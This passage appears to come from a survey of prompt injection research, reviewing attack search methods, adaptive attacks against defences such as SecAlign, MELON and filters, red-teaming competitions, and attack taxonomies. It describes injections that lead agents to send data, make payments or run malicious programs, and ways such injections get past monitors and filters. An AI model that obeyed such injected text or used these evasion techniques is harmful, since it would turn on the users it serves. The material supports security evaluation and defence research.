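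LLM(user's task + document with trigger and instruction) ≡ LLM(instruction alone)

where ≡ means that the two outputs amount to the same thing.

The search draws on about a million combinations of prompts and a set of about 50,000 instructions, so the trigger can't depend on any one of them. It avoids line breaks in the trigger because applications tend to split documents there. It also selects for triggers that barely change the document's embedding, the list of numbers a retrieval system uses to identify what a text is about. An attacker can then hide the instruction in an article on investing, for example, and the application will still retrieve that passage when someone asks about the topic.

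On Llama 3 8B, the triggers succeeded in about 95% of tests, with one attempt per test. Across the models tested, they were far more effective than the best handwritten triggers. But all four main target models were open, and none had the training that later defences use to keep instructions and data apart.

### Searching against models trained to resist

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in data. Both also put special markers around the data and remove any copies of those markers that an attacker has inserted. StruQ trains the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct reply ignores it. SecAlign gives the model pairs of replies and trains it to prefer the one that follows the trusted instruction.

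The defences StruQ and SecAlign both bring the success rate of handwritten attacks close to 0%. Attacks found by computer search succeeded more often against StruQ, and *StruQ* (2024) reports that the defence only partly stops them. *SecAlign* reported a success rate near 0% even for GCG, one of these search methods.

Pandya and colleagues attacked both by optimizing a different score. Their method, ASTRA, first searches for tokens that make the model's attention heads concentrate on the attacker's instruction, giving most weight to the heads with the greatest effect on the output. For each example, it does this for 350 rounds and then runs ordinary GCG for 150. The goal was to make the model print "Hacked". They tested 40 examples against SecAlign.

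| Added tokens | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, ASTRA | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

Pandya and colleagues conclude that attackers do better with more tokens. But the position of the tokens may matter as much as the number, because the first 20 all came after the instruction and the extra ones came before it. In a later test on another model, all the attacks used 30 tokens. Those with half the tokens on each side of the instruction worked about 14% of the time, compared with 3% for those with all the tokens after it.

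The attacker in these tests knew the model's weights and everything in its context window, including the user's request. Few real attackers know that much. Making a model print a fixed word is also easier than making it send a particular file to a particular address. Even so, the results show that a failed search doesn't prove that no working strings exist. GCG had found almost none in SecAlign's own tests, but a better search found many.

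### Why newer models are harder to attack this way

The most careful test on agents comes from Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They took 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's goal, for example by sending an email. They compared GCG with TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which doesn't need the target model's weights. In TAP, a language model writes readable injections and revises the most promising ones based on the agent's responses.

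On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded in 23–24% of attempts and TAP in about 45%. On GPT-5, TAP succeeded in just under 5% of attempts, although its best version broke 30% of the combinations at least once in four separate searches. GCG strings from the small open models worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time. In a test on two of the four kinds of task, random swaps again did at least as well as gradients, at about 33% against 25%.

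They also tested seven other models with GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B. The strings worked 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models, less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3-235B has almost 60 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, so size alone can't account for the failures on other model families. Differences in design and training between families seem to matter more.

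Kurakin and colleagues cite Hofer and colleagues' work as evidence that optimisation-based methods are less effective on larger and more recent models. That is true of the attacks tested, but Hofer and colleagues ran the GCG search only on two 4-billion-parameter models. On larger models, they tested whether strings found using other models still worked. They didn't test whether a search using GPT-5's weights would succeed, because only OpenAI could run one.

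The few searches run directly on larger models have had mixed results. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), GCG failed to find a useful universal suffix for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models agreed to answer but then wrote about Marvel characters or fitness, a problem that restating the request in the opening was supposed to prevent. *The Resurgence of GCG*, however, reports successful attacks on OpenAI's open model with 20 billion parameters.

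The strongest evidence that search still works comes from *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, wrote and improved search algorithms, starting from more than 30 published ones. The agents developed the algorithms on three small models, where the task was to make the model output randomly chosen tokens. The best one then succeeded on all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist injection. The best existing method, after extensive tuning, succeeded on 82%. The agents mostly combined known ideas, so GCG's poor results on some large models may be partly due to weaknesses in GCG itself.

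Agents also make the search harder. A reply that opens by agreeing only roughly predicts whether the model will go on to call the right tool with the right arguments. Searching for a suffix that produces the exact tool call worked even less well, perhaps because a single wrong character can ruin the call. GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details before acting, which gives the user a chance to notice the attack. A model that reasons before it replies has more text in which to return to the user's task, although this made only a modest difference in the Qwen tests.

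### Whether the weakness is permanent

Zou and colleagues compared their attack with adversarial examples for image classifiers, which are pictures with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Years of research had not produced a defence against these examples good enough for wide use, and Zou and colleagues asked whether language models would be just as hard to defend.

Adversarial strings found using small open models now mostly fail on the leading commercial ones. The claim that one string can break nearly every chatbot, which was roughly true of some models in 2023, no longer holds. Keeping its weights secret therefore gives a company real protection from this attack, at least while its models differ enough from the open ones. Hofer and colleagues leave open whether this will last as open models catch up.

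The claim that a search with access to the weights can find a working string has held up better, even against models trained to resist. This matters because many businesses build agents on open models, and an attacker can download the same weights and practise in private. If the developer retrains the model and publishes the new version, the attacker can run the search again.

Keeping the weights secret doesn't stop attacks that need only a model's replies, such as TAP. Attackers can also train a model by reinforcement learning to write injections, as in *Learning to Inject* (2026), or give the work to a swarm of agents. The injections that got past GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' tests were readable and looked like part of the agent's task. One looked like an ordinary bill with payment details, and nothing in it would trigger a perplexity filter.

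## What happens to measured security when the attacker adapts

Many published figures on prompt injection come from static tests, which use a fixed list of attacks written before the defence was known. Real attackers can use adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to how the particular target behaves. A defence that stops nearly every attack on a fixed list may stop very few adaptive ones.

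### How AgentDojo scores an attack

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich built, simulates an office, a travel service, a workplace chat and a bank, each with its own tools. Every scenario combines a user task with an injection task. For example, the user might ask for a summary of today's mail while one of the emails contains an instruction to send a security code to a stranger. When the agent finishes, code checks whether it carried out the injection task. If it did, the attack succeeded, even if the agent also completed the user's task. Each attack normally gets one attempt.

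AgentDojo's standard attacks use the same few wordings whatever the defence. A defence can therefore score well without being much more secure, if its developers trained it on similar wordings or adjusted it until these ones failed. The attacks worked on the models available when they were written, but by mid-2025, according to Kurakin and colleagues, static attacks no longer succeeded on the leading new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leaves out two of the company's older injection tests because recent models score so well that the tests no longer distinguish between them.

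### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The team's four attack methods all repeated the same loop of proposing attacks, scoring them against the defended model, and using the best to write the next batch. The first method used gradients, as GCG does. In the second, a language model proposed attacks and the team trained it further on the results. The third was a genetic algorithm in which a language model rewrote the most promising attacks from each round. The fourth was a competition with over 500 human participants.

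| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted text from the rest | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a computer-optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | every case tested |
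| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections in agent tasks | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | over 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input makes a model forget a secret | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's task | 76–95% |

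The standard AgentDojo attacks had succeeded only about 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign.

The successful attacks show why the static results were misleading. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task to keep the model working on it. The genetic algorithm found injections that presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's. Reminding the model of the user's task doesn't help against these injections, because the model follows them as part of doing that task.

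MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injection, since the second run didn't include the user's request. Even without a description of MELON, the genetic algorithm found injections that happened to work only in the first run, and it succeeded 76% of the time. When the team gave it a description, the algorithm added a condition telling the model to ignore the injection if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

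Many injections got past the filters because they read like ordinary notes about office procedure. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

These experiments favoured the attacker. The genetic algorithm had access to each filter's confidence scores, which a real attacker usually can't see. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attacks plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and mostly followed the tests its developers had used, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. It is also weak evidence about the commercial models of late 2026, since most of these defences were added to older models or small open ones.

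Human attackers did even better than the programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the genetic algorithm succeeded in 69% and the human attackers succeeded in all of them, though this compares one program with the combined efforts of several hundred people.

### New attacks on a model that had done well

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had already found a similar gap in a commercial model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best performers on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

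The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking scenarios, so the weakness wasn't limited to a few office tasks. A real attacker might therefore not need to know much about the setting in advance.

CAISI also examined five injection tasks separately, ranging from emailing a stranger a harmless message to emailing out the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but stealing a large amount of data rarely worked, while getting the agent to download and run a malicious program often did. The average understates the risk, because a malicious program can give an attacker control of the user's computer.

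### What repeated attempts add

When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The increase was smaller than that because some tasks remained hard no matter how often the testers tried.

Even a 1% chance per attempt adds up. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

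1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 = 1 − 0.366 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts usually aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports late-2025 results from the security company Gray Swan, which used very strong attacks. One attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the figures for ten and a hundred would have been 38% and 99%. The gap is much larger at a hundred, presumably because the attacks had already succeeded in the easy scenarios by then. Even so, the 4.7% figure alone would badly understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

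### Attackers trained by trial and error

RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues introduced in October 2025, trains a small language model to write injections. *Heads of Security*, a paper on a defence, describes a typical setup. The attacker, Llama 3.1 8B, is trained on 310 cases from InjecAgent, another static test, and is then evaluated on 100 new cases. An attack succeeds if the target's first tool call names the attacker's tool, even if the arguments are wrong. Kurakin and colleagues' test is harder for the attacker because it also requires the right arguments.

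For each practice case, the attacker writes a batch of injections, a program tries them on the target, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The published settings, which *AutoDojo* (2026) lists, are 32 injections per case and 20 passes through the cases. With 310 cases, that makes

310 × 32 × 20 = 198,400 attempts.

All of this happens before the real attack. Even if the victim receives only one email, a low success rate for a single attempt is less reassuring when the attacker could practise on the same model first.

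RL-Hammer requires only the success or failure of each attempt, so it can attack models whose weights are secret. According to Kurakin and colleagues, it succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. But if every injection in a batch fails, the attacker has nothing to learn from. This is probably why *Heads of Security* (2026) used an easier second target, an undefended open model, when it trained an attacker against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

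*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to open a recipe page, and text on the page asks for a $500 transfer from the user's account. Llama 3.1 8B ignored InjecAgent's original wording of the request. After 20 rounds of training, the attacker, RL-Hammer, made the same request but added that the transfer was already authorised and that the agent shouldn't ask questions, and Llama made the transfer. The new wording still failed against a version of Llama with extra training to resist injections.

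Measured security also depends on how much training an attack method gets. *AutoDojo*, which presents a test that generates its own attacks, first gave every method the same number of attempts. When it gave RL-Hammer and a similar method their full published training, both did better against nearly every defence, although AutoDojo's own attacks were still the strongest against eight of the defences.

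Results for Meta-SecAlign show how much a security score can depend on the attacker. Fixed attacks succeeded 0% to 2% of the time, the trained attacker in *Learning to Inject* about 22%, and the genetic algorithm of Nasr and colleagues 96%. The tests weren't identical, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American government institutes. The competition had 41 scenarios and $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The published success rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from a trial round.

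In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task, such as checking a user's email, reviewing code or operating a website through its screen. The participant wrote one piece of text that the agent would read next. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are lower than they would be in a test like AgentDojo because the attack also had to be hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply hid the attack in only about half of those. The most resistant models, including Claude Opus 4.5, carried out the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts.

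The share of scenarios that participants broke at least once was much higher than the share of attempts that succeeded. They broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks. They were not necessarily inventing new ones, though, because they could reuse wording that had worked elsewhere.

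Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed. That is true of the attacker's knowledge, but participants' skill varied widely, so the average understates what the best of them could do.

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, while those that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. Results from recorded attacks therefore depend heavily on which models the attacks were written for, and most of these were written for models that were easier to break. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have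 to keep changing because attackers do, and recommends such competitions partly for that reason.

### Scores below 1% in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, the recorded attacks had largely stopped working on some of the newest models. Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google DeepMind's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, put the success rate below 1% for recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

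Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) also gives the number of attempts. Gray Swan tested the models on 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks that had worked on many models.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Gray Swan ran these tests without Anthropic's special protections against injection. But the general filters were on and could pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the scores don't measure the new model alone.

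The test has also changed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, while the later system card gives 4.8%. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. The filters may also have had some effect, but an unchanged model can easily look less secure when tested against newer attacks.

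Anthropic also leaves out models that participants attacked in the recent competitions, explaining that these models usually score worse because many of the attacks were tailored to them. Leaving them out makes the comparison between models fairer, but it means the remaining models faced only attacks written for other models. The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 therefore doesn't show how well it would resist people who had spent weeks attacking it.

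OpenAI's figures come from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Single indirect injections succeeded 0.21% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 320 of them would still have a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI uses a stricter measure, which counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt within the attacker's budget.

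The results also depend on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 also occurred when the model was operating a computer.

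### What no successes in 300 trials can prove

Suppose a tester runs 300 attacks and none of them works. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 4.9%.

The tester can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. For example, The Decoder found in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that no attack on the browser agent had succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3/129, or 2.3%.

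This limit doesn't rule out a persistent attacker, who would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts at 1% each. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 5%, the tester would need to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05%, which would take about 5,800 trials without a success.

Both calculations also assume that future attacks will come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which isn't true of an adaptive attacker. CAISI could have run its old attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of times to get a very precise estimate of their 11% success rate, but it would have learned nothing about the new attack that worked 81% of the time. More trials improve estimates for untried attacks only if those attacks resemble the tested ones.

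### A team of agents as the attacker

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether a stronger attacker could still break models that resist the recorded attacks. Their attacker consists of 16 AI agents in teams of two. Each agent can test 20 injections on the target, for a total of 320 queries per scenario. The agents see how their attempts scored, read a ranking of the best ones so far, and leave notes for one another. Each team starts with a description of a strategy that worked in the past.

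The team ran this on their 100 scenarios with harmless goals. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
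| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most resistant model, but an attacker using the same model still broke it in 34 of the 100 scenarios. Twenty-one of those 34 took more than 150 queries, so a test that stopped at 150 would have missed most of them.

The strength of the attacker mattered just as much. With 150 queries, none of the three Flash models broke Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario. In a second comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke about 1% of the scenarios, and the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 broke about 3% each. A company that tested Gemini 4 Argon only with these weaker attackers would have concluded that it was almost completely secure.

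Gemini 4 Argon was better than the other attackers at making its tool call look like something the user's task required, and at rewording injections to seem less suspicious. It also checked the ranking more often and moved on to promising ideas sooner. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are better at injection also tend to be better at other kinds of hacking, because Gemini 4 Argon also did far better than the others on a test of exploiting software flaws. This is plausible, but they compared only five attackers, and the other four didn't follow the pattern closely.

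If better models are better attackers, a model that resists every attacker available at its release could fail against one released a few months later. But defences have also improved. When each Gemini model attacked itself with 150 queries, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted the attacks in 17% of scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon in 87%.

An attacker can do even better by learning from earlier scenarios. The main tests used a fixed list of attack strategies. In another test, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty list and adding each strategy that worked. The share of scenarios in which the target resisted the attack fell from 34% to 5%. The team didn't run this test with Gemini 4 Argon as the target, so its 87% share might also be lower against an attacker that learns.

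Several features of the study limit what it shows about real attacks. Real attackers usually want something harmful, which the target might refuse to do. Kurakin and colleagues reply that a series of harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. The researchers also switched off the filters and other injection defences that Google runs outside the Gemini models. And their attacker received a score after every attempt, which a stranger sending emails to someone else's assistant would not get.

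A smaller experiment suggests that these choices matter a lot. The team used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Google's external defences on. Within 25 queries per scenario, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 scenarios, compared with 2 for an existing open-source attack. In the main test, with harmless goals, no external defences and 150 queries, it had succeeded against the same model in about 89% of scenarios. The experiment changed the goals, the defences and the number of queries together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

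## Whether attacks fall into kinds that a test can cover

A tester can read the code of ordinary software to find classes of similar inputs, as with the mail program's attachment names. That doesn't work for a language model, so researchers have tried sorting attacks into kinds and testing a model against one kind at a time.

### Six ways to build an injection

The most detailed attempt to classify attacks is PIAtlas, a taxonomy in Damianakis and Psounis's survey. They held the attacker's request fixed, such as a request that an email assistant send the meeting notes to an outside address, and asked which other parts of the injected text an attacker could change to make the model comply. They found six and made each one a class.

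| Class | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Presenting the request as a step in the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Imitating a tool result or an earlier turn of the conversation |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | Encoding it or translating it |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming to be the user's boss |
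| Scenario framing | The situation | Placing the request inside a story or a game |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | Forbidding a refusal |

The six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Claiming authority in ordinary prose counts as social engineering, while making the same claim with a fake system tag counts as structural spoofing. The taxonomy leaves out where the text appears, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording. A suffix found by GCG therefore normally counts as obfuscation, like any other meaningless string.

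To see what existing tests cover, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 attacks from public collections. The median attack from the benchmarks combined three techniques from two classes. AgentDojo's attacks used four of the six classes and InjecAgent's used only two. Neither test included scenario framing, so a model that resists all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks may still be highly vulnerable to that class.

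People who attack a live defence seem to use a different mix of attacks from the one in benchmarks. In LLMail-Inject, a competition to get past the defences of a simulated email assistant, 69% of the sampled attacks used obfuscation, compared with 5% of the benchmark attacks. But this is a single competition, and most of its entries failed, so the 69% measures how often attackers tried obfuscation, not how often it worked.

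### Whether attacks of one kind behave alike

Sorting attacks into kinds makes testing easier only if the results for a few attacks of one kind predict the results for the rest. Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that working injections lie in regions, one for each technique. An attacker can reword one working injection into another in the same region, but small edits rarely cross the gaps between regions. If this is right, a tester can start one search in each region and ignore the enormous space in between.

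The paper presents this as a conjecture and tests only part of it. In the test, an encoder model turned each of 4,663 benchmark attacks into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The attacks were then grouped by how close their lists were, and the groups were compared with the technique labels. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups scored 0.51 when the encoder was instructed to represent how a text was built, and 0.36 when it had no instructions. Sorting the attacks by the benchmark they came from scored 0.40.

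So techniques leave traces in the text, but this only weakly supports the conjecture. Two attacks from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques landed in the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs, so the groups evidently depend a good deal on each benchmark's own wording. The experiment also included attacks whether or not they worked, and it measured how similar the texts were, not how a model responded to them. PIAtlas therefore groups texts that attackers build in similar ways, while ordinary testing uses classes of inputs that the program treats alike.

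### Searching one technique at a time

In November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis turned the taxonomy into an automated attacker, AutoPI. In its main configuration, it attacks each scenario as follows.

1. It tries a fixed attack, such as the one that comes with AgentDojo.
2. A language model writes a short injection for each of 132 sub-techniques (PIAtlas's 131 plus an extra entry for meaningless strings). The model's prompt contains a definition of the technique, the user's task, the attacker's goal and the document in which the text will appear.
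3. When an injection fails, a language model acting as a judge reads the record of the agent's actions and gives a reason, for instance that the agent ignored the text as data. The attacking model then writes up to three new variants of the same sub-technique.

This makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts, and the search stops at the first success.

Damianakis and Psounis report the attack success rate alongside a second measure:

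technique coverage = techniques with at least one successful attack ÷ all techniques in the taxonomy

Unlike code coverage, this measure excludes failed attacks, so a low figure can mean either that the model is robust or that the attacker was weak.

The main experiment compared AutoPI with three earlier attackers on 949 AgentDojo scenarios, using Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. PIMiner builds a library of strategies by practising beforehand, Climbing the Hill trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo uses a language model to improve injections step by step. The success rates in the table come from runs with the same limit on computing power for each attacker, except that AutoDojo used about three times that limit and skipped the hardest group of scenarios. The technique counts come from longer runs of the earlier attackers.

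| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 10.4% | 5 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% | 21 |
| AutoPI, one try per sub-technique | 24.4% | 26 |
| AutoPI, with variants of failed tries | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, only rewriting the fixed attack | 68.2% | 20 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search, but used ten fewer techniques. Over 99% of its successful injections contained a claim of authority. AutoPI shows the same trade-off: it broke more scenarios when it rewrote one good attack hundreds of times, but found far fewer techniques that way.

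This comparison is circular, because AutoPI builds its attacks from the same taxonomy that scores them. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this in two ways. When they compared 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from 31 techniques against 22 to 22.9 against 20.4, so many of its extra techniques had worked only rarely. They also measured variety without the taxonomy, by using text encoders to turn the attacks into vectors and measuring how far apart the vectors were. AutoPI was about level with PIMiner on one encoder and behind it on another. It did better on both checks when they left out the scenarios that the fixed attack already broke. AutoPI probably does find more varied attacks, but by a smaller margin than the original counts suggest.

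The results on Claude Haiku 5.5 are based on far fewer successful attacks. AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke 5 each, and the fixed attack alone broke 4. AutoPI's successes covered five of the six classes, against four for Climbing the Hill and one for AutoDojo. The paper's abstract reports these counts as success rates 20% to 50% higher and class coverage 25% to 400% higher for AutoPI, but a handful of scenarios is weak support for those percentages. It is more useful to know that Haiku withstood hundreds of attempts spread over the whole taxonomy in the other 91 scenarios, although the attacker was only a mid-sized open model.

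The experiment on Qwen also suggests that a failed attack is poor evidence that another one built the same way will fail. One try per sub-technique broke 24.4% of scenarios, and adding three variants of each failed try raised this to 42.9%. AutoPI's full search never succeeded with three of the techniques (splitting the instruction into fragments, rewording it and appealing to emotion), but other attackers did. Each of the 34 techniques worked on Qwen for at least one attacker.

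### The weakest class

Suppose that *C* is the set of all classes of attack and *S* is the set that a test includes. Let R_c(f) be the share of scenarios in which model *f* survives the best attacker who uses only class *c*. Damianakis and Psounis take the model's true robustness to be its survival against the class it handles worst, so

min over c in S of R_c(f) ≥ min over c in C of R_c(f)

If a model's robustness is its survival rate against the most successful class of attack, a test that omits that class overstates it. For example, if a model survives each of five classes in 90% of scenarios and a sixth in 30%, a test without the sixth class gives a robustness of 90%, which is 60 percentage points too high. Running more attacks from the other five classes won't correct the error.

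Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts per scenario. When the attacker could use only turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, the model survived in 36%. Presumably the general attacker could also have used turn injection but didn't concentrate on it enough to find the weakness, so an adaptive attack can miss a technique available to it.

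Even the minimum across classes is too optimistic, because a real attacker can switch classes between scenarios. Suppose one class of attack succeeds in 40% of scenarios and another succeeds in a different 40%. The model resists each class in 60% of scenarios, so the minimum is 60%, but it resists an attacker who uses both classes in only 20%. Damianakis and Psounis offer the formula as an illustration and use technique coverage in practice.

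### A higher success rate with fewer vulnerabilities

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a distinct vulnerability as a combination of a consequence, an injection method and a place where the agent reads the attacker's text, for which at least one test attack succeeded. The paper's attacker, also called ASPIRE, keeps a map of how outside text might travel through the agent to a harmful action. One language model proposes tests of unexplored parts of the map, and another refines attacks in the promising parts. The researchers tested each model alone and both together on an agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

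| Search | Tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Refining only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Of the first two, the one with the higher success rate found less than a third as many vulnerabilities as the other. These rates aren't comparable with ordinary AgentDojo results, because ASPIRE chooses its own goals and also writes the user's requests.

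The same mismatch between attack success rate and number of vulnerabilities appeared when He and colleagues added defences. On AgentDojo, the filter PIGuard lowered the attack success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, but removed only 12 of the 96 vulnerabilities. MELON left the rate almost unchanged, at 51.0%, yet removed 18. All six injection methods still worked against each defence.

A tester can complete one part of ASPIRE's map, the list of tools an agent has and sources it reads. The developer knows what these are because ordinary code connects them to the agent. ASPIRE's attacks worked through all 27 sources in its test agents and triggered 52 of the 90 tools that can change something. One attack was written entirely in the name of an empty chat channel, and the agent invited strangers whose addresses it found in that name. A tester could easily forget channel names, but a full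 list of what the agent reads would include them.

### The same text in a different place

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, measured how much the attacker's point of entry matters. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo and put the same text in either the output or the description of a tool that the attacker controls.

Testing two models against attacks in tool outputs shows very little about which is safer against a poisoned tool description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time when placed in a tool's output and 74.6% when placed in its description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in tool outputs, but the same words succeeded 29.4% of the time in a description. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two tests, and about half would have if the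 rankings were unrelated. Cisco likewise found that models rank differently in single-message tests and tests with longer conversations.

For most models, however, testing only tool outputs hid little risk. It understated the higher of a model's two attack success rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The mean was 9.1 points, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4.

Sakib and colleagues also used each model's results on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks to predict which place would be riskier in the fourth. They were right 76.9% of the time. Their full results show that always choosing tool outputs would have been right in 60–65% of cases, depending on how ties are counted. So a model's weakness in one setting carries over to another to some extent. An earlier analysis found no comparable pattern that carried over to unfamiliar families of models.

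### A usable map or a list of old attacks

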